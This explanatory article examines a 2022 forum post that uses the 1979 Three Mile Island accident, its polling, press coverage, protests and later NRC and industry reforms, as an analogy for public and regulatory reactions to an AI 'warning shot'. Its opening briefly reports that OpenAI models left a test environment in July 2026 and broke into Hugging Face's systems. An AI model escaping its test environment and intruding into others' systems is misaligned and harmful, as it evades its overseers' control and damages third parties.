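# Three Mile Island's regulatory aftermath as a model for AI warning shots

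## The 1979 accident and the 2022 argument drawn from it

The Three Mile Island accident was the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania that began on March 28, 1979. It released little radiation, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power and led the government and the industry to change how they managed safety. In September 2022, a forum author writing as NickGabs used it as a guide to what would happen to public opinion and the law if an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused a serious, highly visible accident that nearly everyone survived. The question was hypothetical then, but became less so in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

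In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an event in which AI visibly causes significant harm, short of catastrophe, and so might change minds about larger risks. Definitions vary. Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, meant a widely broadcast signal of existential risk (a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future), with or without damage. *Preparing for a warning shot* limits the term to a public display of misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. NickGabs focuses on visible damage, which makes a reactor accident a natural comparison.

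Under any definition, someone has to decide whether an event was a warning. A comment under the forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what one person sees as a warning, another may see as an easily patched bug. Three Mile Island left less room for that dispute than an AI accident might, because people feared a full meltdown and the accident was a partial meltdown in the same kind of machine.

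### How the reactor lost its coolant

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive fission products in its fuel continue to decay. Water has to keep carrying that heat away. At Three Mile Island, the water drained out while the operators believed the core was covered.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear plants since 1975. According to its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident began at about 4 a.m. in the non-nuclear part of the plant's second unit, when a mechanical or electrical failure stopped the main pumps from sending water to the steam generators, which draw heat out of the reactor's own water circuit. The safety equipment worked at first. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did. The reactor shutdown took about one second, according to the World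 Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, an industry account. Pressure in the reactor's circuit rose at once, and a relief valve opened to lower it.

The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it as steam while instruments in the control room showed it as shut. No gauge measured the water level over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation and a gauge had seemed unnecessary. Operators judged the level from the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the circuit. The water level in the pressurizer read high, so they believed the core had plenty of water.

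With that picture in mind, the operators made things worse. The falling pressure made the reactor coolant pumps vibrate, so they turned the pumps off. They also cut back the flow of emergency cooling water to keep it from filling the pressurizer completely. Each step made some sense given what they could see, but together they deprived the core of coolant. The water level dropped, the fuel overheated, the metal tubes around the fuel pellets ruptured, and the pellets began to melt. According to an older version of the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, about half the core melted, a figure that emerged only later.

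The World Nuclear Association names poor control-room instruments and inadequate emergency training as root causes of the accident. The NRC attributes it to a combination of equipment failures, design problems and worker errors. On either account, the operators' mistakes were hard to separate from conditions in the control room, so much of the later reform dealt with human factors, meaning how training, procedures and control-room design affect operators' errors.

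Very little radiation reached anyone. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the usual background. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. A person at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem. Government agencies collected thousands of samples of air, water, milk, soil and food, and could attribute only very low levels of radioactive material to the accident. The Department of Energy gives the same average dose and, like the NRC, reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public. The NRC regulated the plant and so had reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but other federal agencies and the state of Pennsylvania ran their own studies, and assessments by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible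 effects on physical health. Critics did not accept these findings, and news outlets carried accusations that the radiation had done more damage than the authorities admitted.

### The post and its five claims

NickGabs, a Harvard student and community builder according to the author's forum profile, published *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) on September 26, 2022. The forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The post came out of a summer fellowship at a Stanford group that the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page describes as a collaboration between faculty and students on global catastrophic risks. Stanford Existential Risk Initiative (2022) advertised the fellowship as ten weeks of paid research in Berkeley, primarily for undergraduate and graduate students.

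The author, a student, spent about 50 hours researching and writing the essay, which draws on published scholarship about nuclear politics and the press. Its summary makes five claims and gives each a probability, which few arguments from historical analogy do. The body supports these claims with seven lessons from 1979.

| Claim in the summary | Probability | Lessons in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots can influence the public quickly and strongly | 95% | Lesson 1, on the shift in opinion after the accident |
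| Earlier discussion of the risk (fiction included), media coverage and attitudes to those responsible matter more than the accident's size | 90% | Lesson 2, on size; lesson 3, on fiction and coverage; lesson 4, on distrust |
| Confusion about the technology may hide a threat beforehand, but may increase fear once the threat is clear | 50% | Lesson 5, on public misunderstanding of radiation |
| Advocates are much likelier to make use of a warning shot if they belong to a broader coalition | 85% | Lesson 6, on the allies of anti-nuclear movements |
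| Legislation is likely to be ineffective by default, though industry may do better by regulating itself | 80% for the part on legislation, none for the part on industry | Lesson 7, on regulators and the industry after 1979 |

The 95% claim is a response to people who conclude from how little governments did about pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 that the public will not react strongly to anything. NickGabs points to polls that shifted immediately after the accident, and to President Carter's commission of inquiry, whose report led to a restructuring of the NRC.

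Three of the post's seven lessons concern the second claim, and they contain most of what is original in the post. Reactor accidents had happened in the United States since the 1950s, and some had killed people, yet none drew nearly as much attention as Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths. Public reactions to the Chernobyl meltdown later varied widely across Europe, but not in line with how badly its radiation had affected each country. The size of an accident therefore does not seem to explain the reaction to it. NickGabs suggests that the reaction to Three Mile Island came from the film *The China Syndrome*, released less than two weeks before the accident, together with dramatic television coverage and distrust of a company whose spokespeople gave assurances they soon had to withdraw.

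The author gives a 50% probability to the claim that confusion "may" raise fear. Radiation is invisible and poorly understood, and in 1979 many people inferred that the accident was worse than it was. AI might be similarly strange, and so frighten people more once they notice it. But a "may" claim held at 50% commits the author to very little, and it is hard to say what event would count against it.

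The argument about coalitions is based on a comparison of countries. Anti-nuclear campaigners in the United States, Finland and Germany found larger movements or parties to work with, while those in France did not and failed to stop construction there. On legislation, NickGabs argues that the NRC often lacked the technical knowledge to see which changes a plant needed, while people inside the industry had it. The NRC judges its own reforms much more favorably and credits the changes after the accident with significantly improving reactor safety.

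### Advice to advocates

NickGabs doubts that major legislation on AI risk will come without a warning shot, since abstract arguments seem unlikely to persuade voters or politicians. The post therefore advises people who work on AI governance out of concern for the long-term future to prepare for one. It recommends trying to shape the media environment beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction about an AI takeover, such as a film or a *Black Mirror* episode. It also recommends making use of the suspicion that many people already feel toward big technology companies. Finally, it recommends seeking allies among those worried about algorithmic discrimination or unemployment, but warns that such a coalition could look left-wing and put conservatives off.

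The author gives most weight to preparing concrete policies. Regulating AI well would take even more technical knowledge than regulating reactors, which the NRC apparently could not do well. An alarmed legislature without a detailed proposal would therefore probably pass something useless. For the same reason, advocates might do better to press AI developers to adopt their own rules than to lobby the government.

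Some of this advice conflicts with the rest. Advocates who have spent years encouraging distrust of AI companies will have trouble asking the public to rely on those companies' own rules. One answer can be drawn from the post, which expects an industry to regulate itself to avoid further damage to its reputation. On that view, public anger is useful even when it produces poor laws, because companies act when they fear it. This works only while the anger lasts or companies expect it to return.

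### What a single case can show

The post studies only one accident, and NickGabs says its probabilities come more from prior beliefs than from anything learned about Three Mile Island. The author claims confidence only in the historical facts. NickGabs also acknowledges that an AI accident could play out differently. A meltdown is probably easier for the public to understand and take seriously than harm from an AI system with the wrong goals. American politics has become more partisan since 1979, so the response to an AI accident might split along party lines. By the time of such an accident, the AI industry may also be powerful enough to block legislation, which the nuclear industry could not do.

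Relying on a single case weakens some of the five claims much more than others. One clear example is enough to show that something is possible. The first claim is only that the public is *capable* of a fast, strong reaction, and Three Mile Island is an example of one. A figure of 95% looks reasonable for that claim, or even low.

One case is very little evidence of how often the public will react. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible rate of strong public response, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After a single accident that produced a strong response, their average estimate rises from 50% to about 67%, but the central 95% of the probability still runs from about 16% to about 99%.

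Even that calculation is too generous, because it assumes that someone picked the accident at random. NickGabs chose Three Mile Island because the public did respond, and describes it as one of few recent cases of a widespread public response to a major technological accident. That suggests such responses are rare. Most accidents, including the earlier reactor accidents in the post's second lesson, drew little notice. A low rate doesn't contradict the 95%, since "can" is weaker than "will", but a hurried reader could easily mistake that number for the chance that an AI warning shot will change public opinion. NickGabs gives no figure for that, only a "substantial chance".

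A single case also makes it hard to separate causes. The film, the television coverage, the company's contradictory statements and the accident itself all fell within a few weeks. This matters for the second claim, which ranks the causes. NickGabs also draws on earlier accidents and Chernobyl for that claim, and on several countries for the claim about coalitions, although France and Germany differ in many ways besides the allies their protesters found.

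The obvious remedy is to look at more events. Five months before the post appeared, Kidd had asked whether government responses to COVID-19 and the bombing of Hiroshima could predict how governments would respond to an AI warning shot. Predicting an event from the record of similar ones is called reference class forecasting. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a list of warning signs from several industries that includes Three Mile Island. The group grades each event by the harm done and by its relevance to the problem that activists wanted to address, and describes the policies that followed. An event that kills nobody counts as low harm. Such a list helps identify which features accompany a strong response, but it is less useful for estimating how often a strong response occurs, because its entries appear to be events that people used to promote a policy. Accidents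 that nobody used this way would be missing, so a success rate calculated from the list would be too high.

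## Public opinion, press coverage and protest after 1979

In the post, NickGabs cites poll figures as evidence of a fast public reaction. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterward, each side had about 45%. NickGabs adds that the share with no opinion fell from over 20% to under 10%, and takes this as a sign that people had started paying attention. These figures can't all come from one question asked at one time, because 60% support and 30% opposition before the accident leave only 10% with no opinion.

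NickGabs took the poll figures from a 1994 review by Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap that covers three decades of polls, so the "over 20%" probably belongs to an earlier year or a different pollster. A 1976 survey by Cambridge Reports would fit. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* gives the survey's result as 48% for more plants and 31% against, which leaves 21% in neither group.

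The New York Times and CBS asked the public the same question in July 1977 and again on April 5, 1979, eight days after the accident began. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the NRC's historian, reports that approval of new plants fell from 69% to 46% between the two polls, while disapproval rose from 21% to 41%. These results support the post's main figures. But the share who gave neither answer grew slightly, from 10% to 13%, so the claim that the accident pushed undecided people to take a side looks weak.

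### How much the accident changed

Nuclear power began with broad public support. In a 1960 telephone survey, 64% of Americans wanted to use it for electricity and 6% did not. It had become a national controversy by the mid-1970s, but voters in seven states rejected anti-nuclear ballot measures in 1976, in California by two to one. Two years later, 63% of voters in Montana, which had no nuclear plants, approved sharp restrictions on them.

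The polling firm Louis Harris and Associates asked about new nuclear plants often enough to show when support fell. The table combines a 1975 result from Walker's history with later results from *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published in Resources. That article reviewed more than 40 polls from the nine months after the accident.

| Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents of new plants |
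|---|---|
| August 1975 | 44 points |
| Last poll before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead twice |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The autumn dip followed the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission. NickGabs describes the rebound and this second fall, but not the second recovery. By January 1980 supporters had regained almost half of the lead they had lost since the accident. Their lead shrank by 18 points between 1975 and the eve of the accident and by another 14 from then to January 1980, so on this measure more than half of the decline preceded the accident.

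Harris found that 56% of Americans already opposed a nuclear plant in their community in October 1978, five months before the accident. Polls by the Times and CBS found that approval of a local plant fell from 55% in 1977 to 38% after the accident, when 56% disapproved. The Harris result suggests that much of this shift came before the accident. Views of safety also barely changed, as the share of people who told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and the week after the accident.

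The largest fall in support came later. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and burned. That May, support for new American plants reached a low of 19%, down from 61% in the mid-1970s, according to the polling firm Langer Research Associates. Walker reports that 78% were opposed. Even allowing for the change of pollster, the shift from a 12-point lead to a 59-point deficit is far larger than the one the 1979 accident caused. Some of that loss may have come in the early 1980s, before Chernobyl. Three Mile Island may also have made Americans quicker to believe that Chernobyl could happen to them, since many came to think of the two accidents together. Chernobyl may therefore not explain all of the decline after January 1980, but attributing the whole decline to Three Mile Island would be a bigger mistake.

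Measured support also depends on the question asked. In May 1986, when support for new plants was at its lowest, 54% still opposed shutting down the existing ones. Associated Press polls reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* found that 55% of Americans supported using nuclear power in 1989 and 45% in 1999. According to Resources, pollsters in 1979 could shift opposition by 40 points by changing how much assurance about safety the question gave.

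Opinion can also swing without a major reactor accident, as it did between 2015 and 2016, when opposition to nuclear energy in Gallup's polls rose from 43% to 54% (Common Dreams, 2016). That is more than the net rise of about 7 points, by Resources' calculation, over the nine months around Three Mile Island. The later opposition was not permanent either. In *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy*, Bisconti (2022) found more Americans in favor of nuclear energy than at any time since that series began in 1983.

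NickGabs is right that the public can react quickly. But the strongest reaction lasted weeks, and if a campaign had needed nine months to draft a bill, public opinion would by then have moved partway back to where it was before the accident.

### The film and the news

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 theaters on March 16, 1979, twelve days before the accident. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near-accident at a California nuclear plant. Jack Lemmon plays the control-room supervisor, who discovers that shoddy construction has made the plant dangerous. The utility covers it up. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

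The coincidence made the film useful to journalists. *The Politics of Independence*, Krämer's 2013 study of the film's production and reception, found that television and newspapers drew heavily on its title, story and images to explain what was happening at the plant. A New York Post columnist wrote on March 30 that the public believed Fonda more than the energy secretary. The column is good evidence of how reporters covered the accident, but it gives only a columnist's impression of what the public thought. NickGabs also cites an NRC report that called the film's effect on public perceptions "immeasurable", which is accurate in the sense that the effect is hard to measure.

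The polls cannot isolate the film's effect because Harris asked about safety in October 1978 and not again until the week after the accident, by which time the film had also come out. But the share who thought plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between those polls, so the film alone is unlikely to have frightened many people about safety. It may have mattered more by giving reporters a ready-made story about a lying utility. The War Resisters League campaigned against nuclear power, and its *Classic Revisited* expresses doubt that the film was the main inspiration for the protests that followed, because a real accident was a much more vivid warning.

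The evidence that news coverage in general influenced opinion is better. According to the post, the accident took up 40% of evening television news in its first week. Alan Mazur, a professor of public affairs quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), argued that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. The Harris polls fit that pattern. Support recovered over the summer as the accident left the headlines, then fell in the autumn when the Kemeny Commission's report returned it to the news, although nothing new had gone wrong at the plant. But the report was highly critical, so people may have reacted to its content as well as to the amount of coverage.

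The Kemeny Commission criticized the press less harshly than NickGabs does. It judged the amount of coverage justified and found that the media had generally tried to be balanced, apart from some sensational pictures and a few examples of irresponsible reporting. It mainly complained that many reporters didn't understand what officials told them, and that some stories about radiation were too garbled to be useful.

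Officials gave confusing accounts of the accident. The commission found no systematic cover-up, but it did find that the utility, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. Later in the week the NRC overstated the danger. Because of scientific errors, its experts feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, and the agency was slow to confirm that the danger was unreal. The NRC looked worse still when Congress obtained transcripts of its private meetings and reporters read that its chairman had compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Walker thinks that accusations of deceit were unfair to officials who were trying not to spread rumors. But consistent majorities told pollsters that Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger, while opinion of the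 NRC was about evenly divided.

All this supports the post's argument that distrust feeds a strong reaction, but its argument about confusion is less well supported. NickGabs notes that 36% of people in one poll expected the accident to produce a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot do. But this misunderstanding was at least as common in 1975, when 63% favored building more plants. Harris found that year that 39% believed a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion".

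### Accidents that drew less notice

In January 1961 an explosion at SL-1, a small experimental Army reactor in the Idaho desert, killed its three operators. In 1966 some of the fuel melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Neither accident caused anything like the alarm that followed Three Mile Island in 1979, which fits the post's claim that an accident's size does little to explain how much attention it gets.

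Three Mile Island was the largest reactor accident the country had seen, measured by the number of people who seemed to be in danger and by the damage to a commercial reactor. The SL-1 explosion killed more people, but it happened at a remote military reactor and was over almost at once. Three Mile Island was a commercial plant in a populated area, and officials debated for five days whether to evacuate the people nearby. The accident was also worse than anyone in charge realized. Walker believes that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known that the core had melted.

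Chernobyl also counts against the claim. It released an estimated 7 million curies of radioactive iodine, compared with fewer than 20 at Three Mile Island, and 31 plant employees and emergency workers died soon afterward. Although it happened on another continent, in a type of reactor that American utilities did not use, it turned Americans against new plants far more than Three Mile Island had. The post cites uneven reactions within Europe, but the cases still suggest that an accident's size matters a good deal, and that people judge size by what they think could have happened to them.

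The 1966 Fermi accident better supports another part of the post's argument, that earlier public discussion shapes the response to an accident. Nuclear power had few organized critics at the time. Only in 1975 was the accident at the center of a popular book, *We Almost Lost Detroit*, and by then a national antinuclear movement was ready to use it.

### Protest and allies

The movement against nuclear power grew quickly after Three Mile Island. Ten demonstrations took place across the country on the weekend of April 7 and 8, 1979, and on May 6 at least 65,000 people rallied in Washington, a record for a protest against nuclear power in the United States. Two years earlier, about 2,000 people had marched on the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400. The crowds grew much faster than public sympathy. *Resources* found that the share of Americans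 who sympathized with the movement rose only slightly, as did the share who did not. Only 15 to 20% wanted to close every plant and build no more.

NickGabs attributes the American anti-nuclear movement's success to its allies, which the French movement lacked. It worked with environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons, and some of its organizers came from the civil rights and women's movements. Fonda is an example of how these causes overlapped. After the accident, she and her husband, the activist Tom Hayden, toured 52 cities and used nuclear power as their main argument for public control of large corporations. The Finnish movement built similar alliances, and the German one eventually had the Green Party as an ally.

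Before the accident, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the Union of Concerned Scientists, several environmental groups and the United Methodist Church had all criticized nuclear power in the United States, but its opponents still lost all seven state votes in 1976. After the accident, broad opposition could delay a plant but not always stop it. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut for more than six years while residents fought in court to keep it closed and Pennsylvania's Republican governor asked the NRC to wait. Only about 50 people protested when it restarted in October 1985.

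The comparison with France has a different weakness, because France differed from the other countries in several ways at once. A state-owned company, Électricité de France, built and ran its reactors under a national plan, so opponents could not bankrupt a private utility through delay or put the question on a state ballot. France also had little oil or coal of its own, and after the 1973 oil shock its government saw reactors as the way to depend less on imports. West Germany and the United States had plenty of coal. American utilities also faced slower growth in demand for electricity, which made new plants of any kind harder to justify. Each of these differences is a reason to expect more reactors in France, even if its protesters had found allies.

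Finland, which also lacked coal and oil, helps a little to separate the explanations. Its parliament rejected a new reactor in 1993, which suggests that a shortage of fuel is not enough to make a country expand nuclear power. But parliament approved one in 2002, so the anti-nuclear movement's success there was temporary.

Opinion abroad after Three Mile Island did not follow the strength of the protest movements either. *The Accident Heard Around the World* compared polls from before and after the accident and found large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, but very little effect in Japan or West Germany. In France opposition may even have fallen, although 76% of the French thought the accident serious or worse and only 13% believed that a similar one could not happen in their country. The West German movement eventually won even though the accident had little effect on opinion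 there. Allies probably helped the movements in both the United States and Germany, but it is hard to tell how much from a comparison of four countries that also differ in ownership, fuel and demand.

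## What regulators and the nuclear industry changed, 1979 to 2026

Public alarm about the accident faded within months, but the inquiries that followed changed American plant operations for decades. NickGabs gives the government little credit for this and the industry more. That judgment is hard to test because the NRC and the industry acted at the same time, often on the same problems.

### What the two inquiries recommended

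John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, led President Carter's twelve-member commission, which had six months to finish its work. According to Walker, the White House avoided appointing anyone associated with strong views on nuclear power. The commission saw the accident as a failure of people and organizations. It thought the equipment was good enough that, without human errors, the accident would have been a minor incident. It blamed a "mindset" in which everyone worried about machinery and neglected the people running it, and concluded that the NRC as it stood could not provide an acceptable level of safety.

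The NRC hired the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin to lead a separate inquiry, which cost $3 million. Although many of the agency's own staff worked on it, the Rogovin report called the NRC "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all" and found that the agency had virtually ignored operator training and human factors. These findings are good support for NickGabs's low opinion of the NRC as it was in 1979.

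Both inquiries recommended replacing the five-member commission that ran the NRC with a single administrator. The Kemeny Commission specified an outsider whom the president could dismiss. Carter's advisers objected that this would politicize safety decisions and lose the benefit of several viewpoints, and they saw no support for it among key members of Congress. Carter kept the five commissioners, replaced the chairman, and in 1980 gave the chairman's office more executive power, especially in emergencies. Ralph Nader said the Kemeny Commission's report had "no teeth" because a proposal to halt new construction permits had already narrowly failed within the commission.

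The government most clearly declined the Kemeny Commission's advice on the structure of the NRC, although NickGabs describes the outcome as a significant restructuring of the agency. The White House staff and the agencies involved endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations, many of which dealt with the daily work of inspectors, managers and operators.

### What the NRC changed

The Kemeny Commission called the training of the operators who cut back the cooling water "shallow". In their control room, a mass of alarms sounded at once, with nothing to show which were important. The NRC tightened its licensing requirements for senior operators, called for more simulator training and became more involved in monitoring examinations. It also ordered plants to improve their instruments. An NRC task force had asked for direct readings of the coolant level and the relief valve's position, the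 two things the operators had misjudged.

Some of the most damaging evidence against the NRC concerned warnings it had received before the accident. In 1977 the engineer Carlyle Michelson analyzed how the pressurizer could mislead operators during a small loss of coolant, as it later did at Three Mile Island. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, received drafts but did not pursue them. That year, coolant also escaped through the pressurizer at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and an operator stopped the leak by closing a second valve. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC effectively warned other plants. After 1979 the NRC funded research on small leaks and created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, which collected reports from all operating plants and looked for problems that might recur elsewhere.

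The NRC began placing resident inspectors at plants in 1977. After the accident, it expanded the program to give every operating plant a full-time inspector. It also installed dedicated telephone lines from the plants to its headquarters, because communication had been dreadful in the first hours of the accident. NickGabs writes that even after the reforms the agency often failed to inspect plants at all. That is hard to reconcile with having a full-time inspector at each one, although an inspector on site may not know what to look for.

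Emergency planning caused more conflict. In 1979, officials had debated an evacuation that nobody had properly prepared for. The NRC set two planning zones around each plant, one of about 10 miles for direct exposure to radiation and one of about 50 miles for contaminated food. In August 1980 it ruled that no new plant could operate without a satisfactory emergency plan. The industry feared that a state or county could now block a plant by refusing to help write its plan. Something close to that happened at Shoreham on Long Island. The county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the utility finished a reactor that cost more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially.

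The accident also changed how the NRC thought about risk. Its rules had concentrated on a few large accidents, such as the sudden break of a main pipe. Probabilistic risk assessment instead estimates how likely different chains of smaller failures are to damage the core. A 1975 study for the NRC had used this method and identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, but the agency made little use of it until Three Mile Island provided an example of both. The NRC then spent years arguing over how safe a plant had to be. In 1986 it adopted a goal that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed one-thousandth of the risk from all other accidents.

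The NRC made nearly all of these changes using powers it already had. The president set up the Kemeny Commission, named a new NRC chairman and put forward the reorganization plan. Congress did less. In July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write emergency plans for states that would not cooperate. A 1980 law authorizing the NRC's budget did require emergency-planning standards and raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. Under the old limits, the NRC had fined Metropolitan Edison $155,000 for its violations, but without those limits the total would have been $725,000.

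The post's 80% claim is about legislation, but most of its evidence is about agency rules. A legislature that had to create a regulator would face a harder task than Congress did in 1979.

### How the industry polices itself

The Kemeny Commission recommended industry self-regulation in addition to NRC oversight. It said that obeying government rules does not guarantee safety, so companies must also "set and police" their own standards. It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities were then setting up, could do this. INPO began work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200.

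The utilities had a selfish reason to fund INPO. Another serious accident anywhere could have ruined them all, so even well-run companies had a stake in how the worst-run ones behaved. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament. Executives also wanted to limit how much the NRC would intervene in their management.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experts on loan from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives when they meet. The head of a badly run plant therefore has to face colleagues who know about its problems and whose own companies are endangered by them. Walker quotes a description of this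 as "management by embarrassment". Plants also face financial pressure, since the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has taken the grades into account in setting premiums.

The public does not see the grades. INPO argues that people speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public interest group that had sued for them. Secrecy may well improve the inspections, but it leaves outsiders relying largely on the companies that fund INPO to judge whether it works.

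The best-known test came at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where the NRC discovered in 1987 that operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years. INPO pressed the utility's board to replace the company's top executives, and the board did. Embarrassment alone may not have persuaded the board, because by then the utility was losing money every day on a plant it could not run without the government's permission.

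### Did it make reactors safer?

The post cites a 1982 article by James Temples and a 1989 article by John Campbell for its criticism of the NRC, and only Campbell for its praise of self-regulation. Both wrote too early to judge the long record. According to Walker, the main safety indicators, including emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' total radiation exposure, improved consistently only after the mid-1980s. Temples wrote before this improvement, and Campbell could have seen only its first few years.

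Plants also became more reliable. In the 1970s they produced 50 to 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running constantly at full power. The figure reached 70% a decade later and has been around 90% since the early 2000s. Owners had a commercial reason to want reliability, and it is not the same as safety, but operators have fewer chances to mishandle an emergency when plants rarely break down.

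Walker credits the reforms with reducing the risk of another severe accident. The NRC employed him and sponsored his book, although he writes that it placed no restrictions on him. He is more cautious in a later survey, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), which describes its findings on events after 1979 as "preliminary and tentative" because he and Wellock had not done extensive research in the original records. The NRC published that survey, so neither book is an independent assessment.

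The absence of another meltdown in the United States suggests that reactors became safer, but it is far from proof. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had advised the Kemeny Commission, predicted in 1984 that without great luck a severe accident would breach a reactor's containment within a decade. None did in the United States. But American power reactors had accumulated only about 500 years of operation by March 1979, and have accumulated more than 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor had never changed and exactly one meltdown was going to happen in that whole period, there would be about a 10% chance of it happening by March 1979. The smaller incidents are better evidence because there were many more of them.

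Those indicators cannot show whether the NRC or INPO deserves the credit. Both started their reforms within months of the accident and applied them to every plant, so no group of reactors had one set of reforms without the other. In training, the two sets merged. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to issue training requirements, but the agency relied on INPO's accreditation program until a court ruled in 1990 that the law required binding rules. NickGabs may be right that people in the industry knew more, but the post cannot show that INPO would have worked without the NRC behind it.

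In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's oversight had prevented the damage. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

### Why construction stopped

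Many in the industry thought the reforms went too far. Walker reports their fear that a "big shopping list" of hasty requirements would kill nuclear power, and he agrees that the new rules made plants significantly more expensive. Utilities had canceled 28 plants by early 1985, some of them almost finished, and counts that include reactors not yet under construction are higher. *Forbes* called the nuclear power program the largest managerial disaster in business history.

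But orders had collapsed before the accident. None of the reactors that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 1978 ever produced power. Demand growth had slowed, and regulation had already tightened. NickGabs attributes much or all of the 1980s slowdown to these earlier trends, which is a fair explanation of the decline in new orders.

It is harder to say how much the accident contributed to the cancellations. Walker lists weak demand, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and, at some sites, outrageously shoddy construction. These causes made one another worse. Suppose a utility had borrowed $2 billion for a half-built plant. A safety change that delayed the plant by a year would cost $100 million in interest at 5%, but $300 million at 15%, roughly the rate some utilities paid in the early 1980s. High interest rates could therefore make an otherwise affordable safety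 rule ruinous, so the blame can't be divided cleanly between the accident and the economy.

### How long the reforms lasted

By the 1990s the NRC faced pressure to regulate less heavily. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled its funding, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it became less burdensome. In 2000 the agency introduced a new oversight system, which relied more on numerical indicators and concentrated inspections on the equipment that mattered most to risk. Supporters considered this a sensible use of the lessons of risk assessment, while critics thought the NRC was giving in to pressure. Davis-Besse became an example for the critics in 2002.

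Congress went further in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2. In it, Congress directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which the NRC cites as the basis for its current rewrite of its rules. The Kemeny Commission had wanted the opposite emphasis, with regulators presuming in favor of a safety improvement unless the cost clearly outweighed it.

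Two of the resulting rules are final. One lets companies support a license application with test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have demonstrated. It was the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order, according to the agency's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The other speeds up hearings in which opponents contest a license. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that most cases, which often took several years, should now take about one, partly because hearings will start before the NRC's staff finish their technical review.

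A third rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to new designs and significant safety questions. The NRC announced it in November as a "direct final rule", which skips the usual proposal stage. An agency normally withdraws such a rule if it receives significant objections. Gayed (2026) calculates in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investor newsletter, that the rule would end compulsory reviews for 85 license renewals. Comments are open until December 17, 2026.

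The new rule partly follows the advice of the Kemeny Commission, which also thought in 1979 that the advisory committee should not have to review every application. But the commission wanted the committee to choose its own cases, and to have a larger staff and new powers to intervene in hearings and force the agency to answer. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) presents the rule mainly as a way to focus the committee's expertise and meet licensing deadlines.

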